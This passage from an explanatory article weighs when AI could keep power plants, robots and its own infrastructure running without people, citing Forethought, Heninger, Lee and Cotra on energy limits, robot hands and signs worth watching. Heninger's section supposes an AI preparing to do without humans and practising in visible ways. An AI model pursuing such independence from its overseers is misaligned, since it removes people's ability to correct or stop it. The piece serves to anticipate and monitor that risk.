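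In the very long run, Forethought expects energy rather than raw materials to limit the number of robots on Earth. It calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could run 100 trillion humanoids at 100 watts each. Today's robots would use about four times as much power if they worked continuously, which would lower the limit to about 25 trillion. Energy could therefore be a minor problem when a robot economy is young but eventually limit its size.

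A last stage would use machines at or near molecular scale, which might double in days or weeks. Cotra also thinks AI could become self-sufficient through small, partly biological machines instead of humanoids. Nobody has built either kind of machine, but either would make most of this argument obsolete, because it might grow its own energy supply.

### Which steps are worth watching

If Heninger is right, an AI preparing to do without people would have to practise, and its practice would be visible. An obvious place to look would be a data centre whose owner had removed the staff from its private power plant. Most such owners would just be trying to save on wages, so finding one of these plants wouldn't prove much about intentions, though it would show how far the technology had come.

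Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their price and how easily they can be repaired. He adds that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do a lot if engineers redesigned machines for them, for example by fitting bigger knobs. In energy, the sign to watch for would be refineries and substations with valves designed for robots, standard mounts and pumps that a robot can replace as a single unit. He would take a rapid rise in the number of even mediocre humanoids as evidence that he was wrong.

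Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain that keeps AI running, including the power plants, and to count how many people each step needs from year to year. She would also track the quality of robot hands. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, she would move her dates for this route later.

In a later essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she proposes three thresholds for any industry. An industry reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce something, however badly. It reaches parity when removing the machines would hurt output more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output. She expects that every country would depend on a fully automated military by the time AI production reached supremacy.

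A power plant can run without people for a while on maintenance they did earlier, so a short unattended run does not show that machines can run it adequately. The three days that the gas turbines ran unattended were too short to show this. A proper test would last longer than the equipment can go without attention. Machines would have to take a generator past its oil change, a solar farm past its first failed inverters or a refinery through a planned maintenance shutdown, and then keep it running.

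On Forethought's account, the earlier sign would be utilities sending out line workers with a few weeks of training and an AI in their headsets. That would mean the shortage of skilled people was already easing, years before any robot did the repairs.
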